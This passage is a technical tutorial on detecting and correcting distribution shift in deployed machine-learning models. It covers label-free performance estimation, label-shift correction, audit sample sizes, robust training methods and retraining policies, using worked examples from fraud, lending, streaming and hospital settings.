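Monitoring the model's uncertainty instead of its inputs avoids some irrelevant alarms. For example, a change in lighting can alter every pixel of an image, but it triggers no alarm if the model is as confident as before. According to DataEval's guide, this kind of monitoring also triggers no alarm when the model is confidently wrong.

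Software can help by measuring changes in the data separately from changes in performance. The *dashi* library (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) has a module for each, which compares periods or hospitals. The performance module needs labels.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that teams who can label a few cases quickly label the ones the domain classifier is most certain are new, and check the model on those. If the model makes many errors on them, there is good reason to worry. But these cases are the least like the old data, so the model's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its overall error rate.

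### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates the error rate itself. It assumes covariate shift, so cases with the same input have the same average loss as before, and it corrects for changes in how common each input is. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's average loss on input x. Then

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f)=\sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\underbrace{\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}}_{w(x)}\,\ell(x).$$

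The second step only multiplies and divides by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, but it turns an average over new data into a weighted average over old data, for which labels exist. With n old test cases, the estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{dep}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a fraud model misclassifies 5% of shop payments and 20% of online payments. In the old data, 90% of payments were in shops, so the error rate was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Now half of all payments are online, so each shop payment in the old test data gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each online payment gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 old test cases, the model got 45 shop payments and 20 online payments wrong. After weighting, these count as 25 and 100 errors, which gives an error rate of 12.5%. This matches the direct calculation, 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%.

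The estimate is less certain than the old score because it depends heavily on the 100 online payments. The 95% margin of error grows from about ±1.5 to ±4 points. A random sample of about 265 new payments would give an equally precise estimate, if someone could label them.

Real data rarely fall into two neat groups, so practitioners often get the weights from a domain classifier. If h(x) is the classifier's probability that a case with input x is new, then

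$$w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

Of 1,000 old and 1,000 new payments, 100 old and 500 new ones would be online. The classifier should therefore give an online payment a 500/600 probability of being new, which leads to the correct weight of 5.

Estimates made with these weights can be badly wrong. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues tested the weights in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), using models trained on US census data from some states and years to predict incomes in others. In cases where the model's average error rose by 24 to 34 percentage points, the estimates were off by 17 points on average. The relation between people's characteristics and their incomes probably differs between states, which would violate the assumption of covariate shift.

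Amoukou and colleagues' own method was off by 5.5 points in the same cases. It divides each input and the model's prediction into ten ranges, then finds weights that make the old data match the new data's share of cases in every range, without estimating the full ratio of the two distributions. Of the sets of weights that do this, it chooses the one closest to equal, so that a few old cases can't dominate the estimate.

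Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new case must appear in the old labelled data. If the bank had never processed online payments, reweighting its old data could not show how well the model performs on them.

Overlap can fail because of earlier decisions. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, known as selective labels, together with covariate shift. If π(x) is the probability that an old case with input x received a label, each labelled case gets the weight

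$$\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(x)}.$$

If the lender approved one in five applicants of a certain kind, each approved borrower also stands in for four who were refused. This works only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded inputs were equally likely to repay. That assumption would fail if a loan officer noticed something relevant to repayment that the form didn't record and used it to decide. Ulichney and Coston note that neither this assumption nor covariate shift can be tested directly with the available data. If the lender refused every applicant of some kind, the approval rate π(x) is zero and the formula divides by zero.

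The full method combines these weights with a second model that predicts the loss from the inputs. On intensive-care records, the method's estimates tracked the true error more closely than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

### Estimating label shift from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, a model's predictions can be used to estimate how common the outcome has become. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients were ill. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases, so it isn't the true rate of pneumonia, but the model's error rates from before the shift can be used to correct for both.

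A confusion matrix counts how often a model predicts each class for cases that truly belong to each class. Under label shift, the rates for each true class stay fixed, so

$$P_{\text{dep}}(\hat y)=\sum_y P_{\text{train}}(\hat y\mid y)\,P_{\text{dep}}(y).$$

The left side is the share of new cases that receive each prediction, and the first factor on the right comes from old labelled data. That leaves one equation per class to solve for the new class frequencies. With two classes, the solution is

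$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

The earlier diagnostic test, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flagged 116 out of 1,000 people in the screening programme. The estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%, which is correct and did not require confirming any diagnoses.

The method works even for a biased or inaccurate model, but Lipton and colleagues require three conditions. Label shift must be the only change. Every class in the new data must have occurred in the old data. And the equations must have a unique solution, which rules out a test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a test flags ill and well people at the same rate.

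Estimates for rare outcomes are unreliable. With 1,000 people, the 2% estimate has a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points from random variation alone. If the true specificity were 89% instead of 90%, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. The 2% estimate would be too low if the new patients had milder symptoms that the test often missed.

When both the inputs and the labels shift, neither correction is enough. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) handles some of these cases by assuming that only the label and a few inputs have changed, and that the other inputs keep the same relation to them.

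### Using the model's own confidence

A well-calibrated model's average confidence on new data is an estimate of its accuracy on that data.

The same idea works for other measures. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for a yes-or-no model that flags every case with a probability p of at least t:

$$\widehat{TP}=\sum_{p\ge t}p,\qquad \widehat{FP}=\sum_{p\ge t}(1-p),\qquad \widehat{FN}=\sum_{p<t}p,\qquad \widehat{TN}=\sum_{p<t}(1-p).$$

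The predicted probabilities can be used to calculate the expected numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Suppose four payments have fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the bank flags those above 0.5. It should expect 1.6 true positives, 0.4 false positives, 0.3 false negatives and 1.7 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 3.3/4, or about 83%, the estimated precision is 80% and the estimated recall is about 84%.

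Neural networks are often overconfident, so accuracy estimates based on their confidence tend to be too high. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on labelled validation data.

With a single T for all classes, average confidence can match overall accuracy even when the estimates for individual classes are wrong. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and these errors can cancel out in the average. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. Compared with earlier methods,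 it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks where the model outlines objects in an image.

All these corrections use old data, and a model calibrated on it may not be calibrated on new data. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a method, PAPE, that gives the old cases importance weights before calibrating the model. The researchers tested PAPE on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets, training the models on data from 2015 and estimating their performance on later batches of 2,000 people.

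The table shows the average error of each estimate, divided by the standard error of the score on a batch of that size. Because scores vary by chance from batch to batch, even an estimate equal to the model's exact expected performance would have an average error of about 0.8.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the old score still holds | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
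| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Calibrated confidence with importance weights (PAPE) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE was the most accurate, but the simpler methods achieved most of the improvement. When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, assuming the old score still held was accurate enough. Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, which develops software for this kind of monitoring, so results from other teams would be useful. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with synthetic data that the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

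No version of this method can detect concept shift. In the streaming example, after the rival's campaign begins, the model is still 95% confident that each active customer will stay. Its average confidence still implies an accuracy of 91.5%, but its true accuracy is 73.5%.

### A limit on how much worse a model can get

A team may not want to assume covariate or label shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the new error rate that requires neither. Let H be the set of rules that a learning method can choose from, and let h be the yes-or-no classifier it chose. With probability at least 1 − δ,

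$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on the old distribution.
- $\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the inputs have changed. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree on the old data and on the new data. This term is the largest difference that any pair of rules produces. It needs no labels, and a domain classifier of a suitable kind can approximate it. If the classifier's accuracy is a on equal numbers of old and new cases, the term is 2a − 1.
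- The square-root term allows for having only m unlabelled cases from each distribution. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the rules in H are.
- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new data at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ more often than on old data. On old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on new data is therefore at most the sum of its error on old data, $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$, and λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* on old and new data.

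The limit is usually too loose to use as a forecast. For example, a linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11. With 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution and δ = 5%, the square-root term alone adds about 60 percentage points to the limit. With a million cases from each, it adds 7 points.

More unlabelled data can't solve the problem with λ, because λ includes an error rate on the new distribution. In Kellis's example, a second hospital has the same patients as the first, but every label is reversed. The divergence is zero, and the model is perfect at the first hospital. But any rule with error rate e at the first hospital has error rate 1 − e at the second, so the two rates always sum to 1, and λ is 1. If the labels had not been reversed, λ would be 0. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so the team can't use them to tell whether the labels are reversed.

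*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) note that limits of this type contain a term, λ, that nobody can estimate without labels from the new distribution. A team with enough labels to estimate λ could use them to measure its model's error rate directly. Amoukou and colleagues add that when λ is large, no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate estimate.

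### When customers change and when the records change

In October 2026, Leest and colleagues showed how estimates can go wrong when the team doesn't know whether the customers or the data pipeline has changed. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, a method that moves one set of data points onto another while keeping the overall movement as small as possible. To estimate performance, optimal transport pairs each new record with a nearby old one and copies the old record's label. This amounts to assuming that only pipeline shift has occurred.

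In the earlier streaming example, recorded activity fell by the same amount whether people listened less or a table join failed. In both cases, importance weighting estimates 75.8% accuracy, which is correct only if people listened less, and optimal transport estimates 51%, which is correct only if the join failed.

Leest and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated both changes in real streaming data. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

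| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A table join failed for half of customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened, each method did worse than assuming the old score still held. The old score was closest to the truth in that case, so the two changes may have partly cancelled each other out. A team that picks the wrong method can therefore end up with a less accurate estimate than the old score.

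Their proposed method, counterfactual model testing, uses the pipeline's own logs to separate the two kinds of change. Many systems record whether each join succeeded, how old a stored table was, or which version of a program calculated an input. If the logs show that the join now fails for half the customers, the method damages the old labelled data in the same way. It picks half the old customers at random, replaces their activity with zero, and runs the model on the result.

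The team then uses importance weighting to account for changes in the customers, but calculates the weights only from inputs that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. The weighted score on the damaged old data is the estimate of current performance. To estimate how much a repair would help, the team repeats the calculation without the fault and compares the two scores.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, the streaming data, taxi journeys and loan defaults. They simulated missing inputs, outdated inputs, and changes in how the pipeline calculated an input. The table shows the average estimation error, in percentage points, when inputs were missing.

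| Data | Measure | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | Accuracy | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| TableShift | F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Streaming | Accuracy | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Streaming | F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loan default | Accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Loan default | F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

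The proposed method was best in every row except the last, but its estimates were still far from exact. On the streaming data, its F1 estimates were off by almost seven points on average.

The method may be more useful for deciding what to repair first. In week 6 of a 12-week demonstration with five simulated faults, a join was failing for many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting how the pipeline classified payment methods would have helped most. In week 9, the method correctly identified a fault in currency units as the most important to repair. Without the correction for changes in the customers, it would have estimated that this repair made performance slightly worse.

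The main weakness of the evidence is that Leest and colleagues created the faults themselves. In the main experiments, they also gave the method a correct list of the faults and all the records it needed to reproduce them. Real faults may not appear in the logs, or may affect some customers more than others. When four faults occurred at once and the list was incomplete, the method's estimates were worse, but they were still better than those from importance weighting as long as the list included at least one of the faults. The researchers did not test what happens when a team misidentifies a fault.

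The method also can't reproduce a change in customers that doesn't appear in the unaffected inputs. In week 8 of the demonstration, it missed a sharp drop in performance that would have occurred even without the simulated faults. The share of customers leaving had almost doubled since the previous week, and the study doesn't establish why.

### How many labels does an audit need?

A small random audit avoids these assumptions. The team draws new cases at random, finds the true answer for each and counts the model's errors. If the expected error rate is p and the team wants a 95% margin of error of ±m, it needs about

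$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

labels. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

| Expected error rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 12.5% | 168 | 467 | 1,050 | 4,202 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

A few hundred labels are often enough to decide whether to act. If the bank's error rate had risen from 6.5% to 12.5%, an audit of about 160 payments would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. An audit can also check the assumption behind an estimate. Suppose importance weighting gives an estimated error rate of 12.5%, but the model gets 50 of 200 audited payments wrong. The 95% interval for the true error rate is about 20% to 31%, so covariate shift alone is a poor explanation for the errors.

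Fewer labels may be enough under stronger assumptions. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) reports accurate estimates from as few as 10 labels, using a statistical model of how the classifier's scores are distributed in each class. Without such a model, one error in 10 labeled cases is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

Measuring performance on rare outcomes takes many more labels. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five frauds, too few to estimate what share of fraud the model catches. Estimating a recall of 80% to within ten points takes about 60 frauds, or about 12,000 random payments. Measuring precision takes far fewer labels because the team only has to check flagged payments, and about 100 of them will give a margin of ten points or less. For recall, the team can save work by checking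 a larger share of the high-scoring payments. It must then weight each payment by the inverse of its chance of selection, and it still needs to check some low-scoring payments because the missed frauds are among them.

Auditing a model's predictions requires finding the true answers early. An investigator can phone a customer about a suspicious payment today, but nobody can look up whether a borrower will default next year. In that case, the team can still audit the inputs by comparing a random sample of the model's records with the original sources. If a join fails for 5% of customers, a sample of 59 records has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

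## Choosing and testing a remedy

Retraining, the obvious response when a model gets worse, can hide a problem instead of solving it. In the invented streaming example, a failed table join reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 51%. Repairing the join would restore accuracy to 91.5%, and retraining on the faulty records would raise it to 89.5%. But the retrained model would be useless, because it would predict that every customer will stay. That is the most accurate rule when only 15% of the customers now recorded as inactive leave. If someone later repaired the join, the retrained model would estimate an inactive customer's risk of leaving at 15%, when it is really 60%.

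### Match the remedy to the cause

The table gives the first remedy to try for each kind of shift and its effect in the streaming example.

| Cause | First remedy | Effect in the streaming example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline shift | Repair the pipeline | Accuracy returns from 51% to 91.5% |
| Label shift | Correct the probabilities and reset the threshold | Risk rises from 60% to 77% for inactive customers and from 5% to 11% for active ones; accuracy stays at 87.5% |
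| Concept shift | Retrain on recent outcomes | Risk for active customers rises from 5% to 25%; accuracy stays at 73.5% |
| Covariate shift | Collect data on inputs that were rare in training | None, because the model had already learned both groups' risks correctly |

Retraining after the concept shift corrects the predicted probabilities but doesn't improve accuracy, because an active customer is still more likely to stay than to leave, so the model still predicts that every active customer will stay. The corrected probabilities matter if the company sends an offer to everyone whose risk of leaving is above 20%. To predict which active customers will leave, the model would need a new input, such as whether they had recently cut back on their subscription.

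When a model does badly on a group because the training data contain too few examples of it, the remedy is to collect more examples from that group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how each subgroup's share of the training data affects performance. It cites evidence that equal shares, a common choice, can be suboptimal. That makes sense if one group is harder to predict and needs more examples to reach the same error rate as another.

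### Recalibrating for a new prevalence

Under pure label shift, a team can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Let p be a calibrated probability from the old setting, π the old prevalence and π′ the new one. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The earlier diagnostic test moved from a clinic where 20% of patients were ill to a screening programme where 2% were. The odds of illness fell from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204, so the correction multiplies all the odds by about 0.082. In the clinic, an alarm meant a 69% chance of illness, or odds of 2.25. In the screening programme, the odds after an alarm are 2.25 × 0.082 ≈ 0.184, or a probability of about 16%. This matches the direct count of 18 true alarms out of 116.

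The same formula works for a model that gives each patient a different score. A score of 30% becomes 3.4%, and a score of 90% becomes 42%. Suppose doctors want to investigate anyone whose true risk is above 10%. They can either correct the scores and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to about 58%, but doing both would correct for the same change twice.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the new prevalence. If the true figure were 1% instead of 2%, an alarm would mean an 8% chance of illness, not 16%. The correction also assumes that the model's input data for ill people follow the same distribution as before.

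A team with recent outcomes can avoid that assumption by fitting a new conversion from scores to probabilities. Isotonic regression, for example, finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the observed frequencies. It can correct uneven errors, such as scores that are too high only for high-risk patients, but it needs enough outcomes to avoid fitting noise. Neither kind of recalibration can fix a model that ranks cases poorly.

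### How robust training works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so it can produce a model that does well on most groups but badly on one. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models tested across several domains, such as different hospitals or cameras. One has an error rate of 30% in every domain. The other makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 50% in the rest. Ordinary training favours the second model because its average error rate is lower, at 25%.

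Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) would choose the first, because it minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f\max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of model f in group g. In practice, the method gives each group a weight, multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta R_g}$ after each training step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0 and 0.5, their weights become 38% and 62% after one step with η = 1. The method can't protect a group that is missing from the training data. If one group's labels are very noisy, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so training may concentrate on noise.

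Other methods look for features that are stable across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features φ for which the same classifier w is the best possible in every training domain e:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\quad\text{for every } e.$$

Suppose that predicting cows from the grass in the background is correct 95% of the time at one farm and 70% at another, while predicting them from the animal's shape is correct 90% of the time at both. The best classifier would give grass more weight at the first farm than at the second, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) should favor shape. If grass were 95% accurate at both farms, it would look like a stable feature, and IRM would have no basis for rejecting it.

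CORAL makes the features' means and covariances match across domains. Domain-adversarial training trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the model to produce features that make this network fail. Neither method needs labels for the matching, so both can use unlabelled data from the place of deployment. But matching can do harm when an outcome is more common in one domain than in another. For example, pneumonia might affect 40% of patients at one hospital and 5% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model must flag the same share of patients at each, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 35%.

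### Adapting while the model runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only the new inputs. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide it by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. If a new camera makes every picture darker, the means and standard deviations stored from training no longer fit. A simple remedy is to recalculate them from each new batch of images.

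*Tent* (2020) also adjusts the learned scale and shift to make the model's predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90:10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy doesn't depend on the true answer, so the method can also make a wrong prediction more confident.

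*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested both methods on small photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Recalculating the means and standard deviations raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3, so most of the benefit came from the simpler step. Tent raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the most severe.

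Each method did worse than the unchanged model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in appearance, such as brightness or fog, where the model was already at least 90% accurate. A team should therefore compare the adapted model with the original in each condition it expects, including normal ones. The benchmark changes only the images and keeps the classes in their original proportions, but in deployment a batch might be almost all cats. The batch's means would then reflect the cats as well as the camera, and correcting for those means could remove useful information.

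### Does robust training beat ordinary training?

Many papers report that their method beats ordinary training, often on the basis of an unfair comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, using the same networks and data augmentation (random crops and colour changes) for all nine and trying 20 random choices of settings for each. The study used seven image datasets, hid one domain at a time for testing, and was repeated three times, which meant training 45,900 networks in total.

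Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. CORAL, the best alternative, averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%. They tried three rules for choosing the settings, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of them. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results they had found in earlier papers. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

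A result on coloured digits shows why choosing the settings is hard. The relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. When the researchers chose settings using labels from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only validation data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Better settings for IRM existed, but the researchers needed labels from the new domain to find them.

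Later studies found similar results for other kinds of shift. None of the methods tested in *Wild-Time* consistently beat ordinary training when the data changed over time. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) notes the same conclusion from two benchmarks of tabular data.

Large pretrained models have changed this somewhat. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) started from a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web. Without further training, it averaged 71.5% on five datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the training domains reduced this to 65.5%, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from the web. CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to the original, reached 78.1%.

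That gain is much larger than any in the 2020 study, although Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended instead of tuning all the methods equally. The gain also depended on how well CLIP had matched the images with their labels before fine-tuning. CLIPood scored 84.7% on images that CLIP had matched well, but 57.1% on images it had matched poorly.

Results from other work on pretrained models are also mixed. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) puts the accuracy of fine-tuned models at around 60% on large shifts. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), giving a model information about the domain improved most results, but the largest models gained little or nothing. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning a medical imaging model worked significantly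 worse than a method that left its pretrained features unchanged.

The best recent comparison in which every method was tuned equally is Dong, Li and colleagues' *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). They trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The table shows average accuracy in domains the models had not seen, except in the last column, which is for models trained on data from the test domain.

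| Task | Ordinary training | Best of eight specialised methods | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

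Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for the last task but not for motor faults, where the best method gained eight points. Choosing a method in advance is the harder problem, because MBCD did best on kitchen videos but worst on motor faults, below even ordinary training. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test scores also makes specialised methods look more useful than they would be to someone who had to choose beforehand.

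As of 2026, some methods sometimes beat ordinary training, but none is a safe default. A team should try ordinary training first and adopt an alternative only if it does better on held-out domains. In all four tasks, data from the new domain helped more than any training method, so labelling some of that data is often a better use of effort than trying other methods.

### Intensive-care models from 2008 to 2019

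The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on the Boston intensive-care records of patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. They then tested the networks on later patients. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101), for sepsis in 2017–2019.

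They then retrained on data from 2008–2016, in the ordinary way and with GroupDRO, IRM and methods that match features across periods. For some of the matching methods, they also used unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. Ordinary retraining raised AUROC by up to 0.049. The specialised methods did about as well, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

The table shows what this would mean for 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, if doctors act on any risk above 10%.

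| Trained on | Tested on | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, plus domain-adversarial training on 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Newer labelled data helped, and the adversarial method made almost no further difference. Tuning had mostly chosen settings that gave the specialised methods little influence, but Guo and colleagues found that giving these methods more influence didn't help either. They cite earlier work showing that matching methods fail when either the outcome rate or the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

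Pretraining on health records looks more promising. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained networks at Stanford to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's history. They used the networks' internal features as inputs to simple models that predicted four hospital outcomes. On tasks where performance declined, AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for simple models that used counts of codes. Larger pretraining sets gave better results, but they also contained more recent patients, so size may not be the only reason.

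### All the history or a recent window?

Adding old data reduces random error but can bias a model toward outdated relations. Suppose a lender has 200 similar borrowers a year and wants to estimate their current default rate. The rate was 10% for four years and then rose to 15% in the latest year. An estimate from the latest year alone will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points because of chance. Pooling all five years reduces the random error to 1 point but gives an average of 11%, so the estimate will typically be off by about 4 points. If the rate had risen only to 11%, pooling would be better, with a typical error of 1.2 points instead of 2.2.

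The best training window depends on how fast the relation between inputs and outcomes changes and how much data arrives. A team can choose one by training models on windows of different lengths that end at several past dates, then testing each model on the period that followed. After an abrupt change, such as a new coding system, translating the old records may be better than discarding them. Nestor and colleagues did this by grouping codes into clinical concepts.

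Drift-Resilient TabPFN is designed to use the history to predict how the relation will change next. Helli and colleagues trained a network on millions of synthetic datasets in which the causal relations between variables changed over time. The network can then take a real dataset with dates, search it for similar trends, and make predictions for later periods without further training or tuning.

On 18 small datasets, its accuracy on later data was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest of the other methods, and its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. These are large improvements, but eight of the datasets were synthetic, which may favour a network trained on synthetic changes. A method like this can extend a gradual trend, but past data provide little basis for predicting a sudden change, such as a new law.

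### Fixed dates or triggers?

Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, but some updates will be unnecessary and others will come too late. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared scheduled updates with triggered ones, using data on 1.35 million loans. They trained a default-prediction model on loans from before 2010 and tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibration costs one. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

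| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Update selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities but left the ranking unchanged, as expected. Selective updating cost 73% less than yearly retraining, and its AUROC was 0.020 lower. Rahman and Tabassum describe this loss as modest, but it is about 40% of the 0.053 that yearly retraining gained over never updating.

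The 73% figure depends on the assumed costs. Rahman and Tabassum report one retraining and two recalibrations for the selective policy, which add up to seven units. The other five units are probably for training the first model. In that case, the saving would be 56% if recalibrating cost as much as retraining, and 78% if it were free.

The selective policy may also have had an unfair advantage. Rahman and Tabassum say that they set its thresholds using loans from before 2010, but elsewhere they describe choosing the thresholds from results for the test years, which a lender in 2010 would not have had. The study also recalibrated the model using outcomes for the previous year's loans, but a lender may have to wait several years to learn which of those loans will default.

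A more basic weakness of the trigger rule is that it does nothing when the inputs have changed little, even if AUROC has fallen sharply. It would therefore miss the concept shift in the streaming example. A safer policy would let a drop in measured performance trigger a review by itself, use changes in the inputs as an early warning, and set a maximum time between reviews.

### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

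Retraining can go wrong when people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital model identifies a group of patients with a 30% risk of infection. Staff take extra precautions, and only 10% become infected. A model retrained on those outcomes will learn that the group's risk is 10%. If staff act only on risks above 20%, they will stop taking precautions, and the infection rate will rise to 30%.

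Before retraining, a team should record which predictions people saw and what they did in response. The retrained model can then estimate a patient's risk without extra precautions, but only if some similar patients received none.

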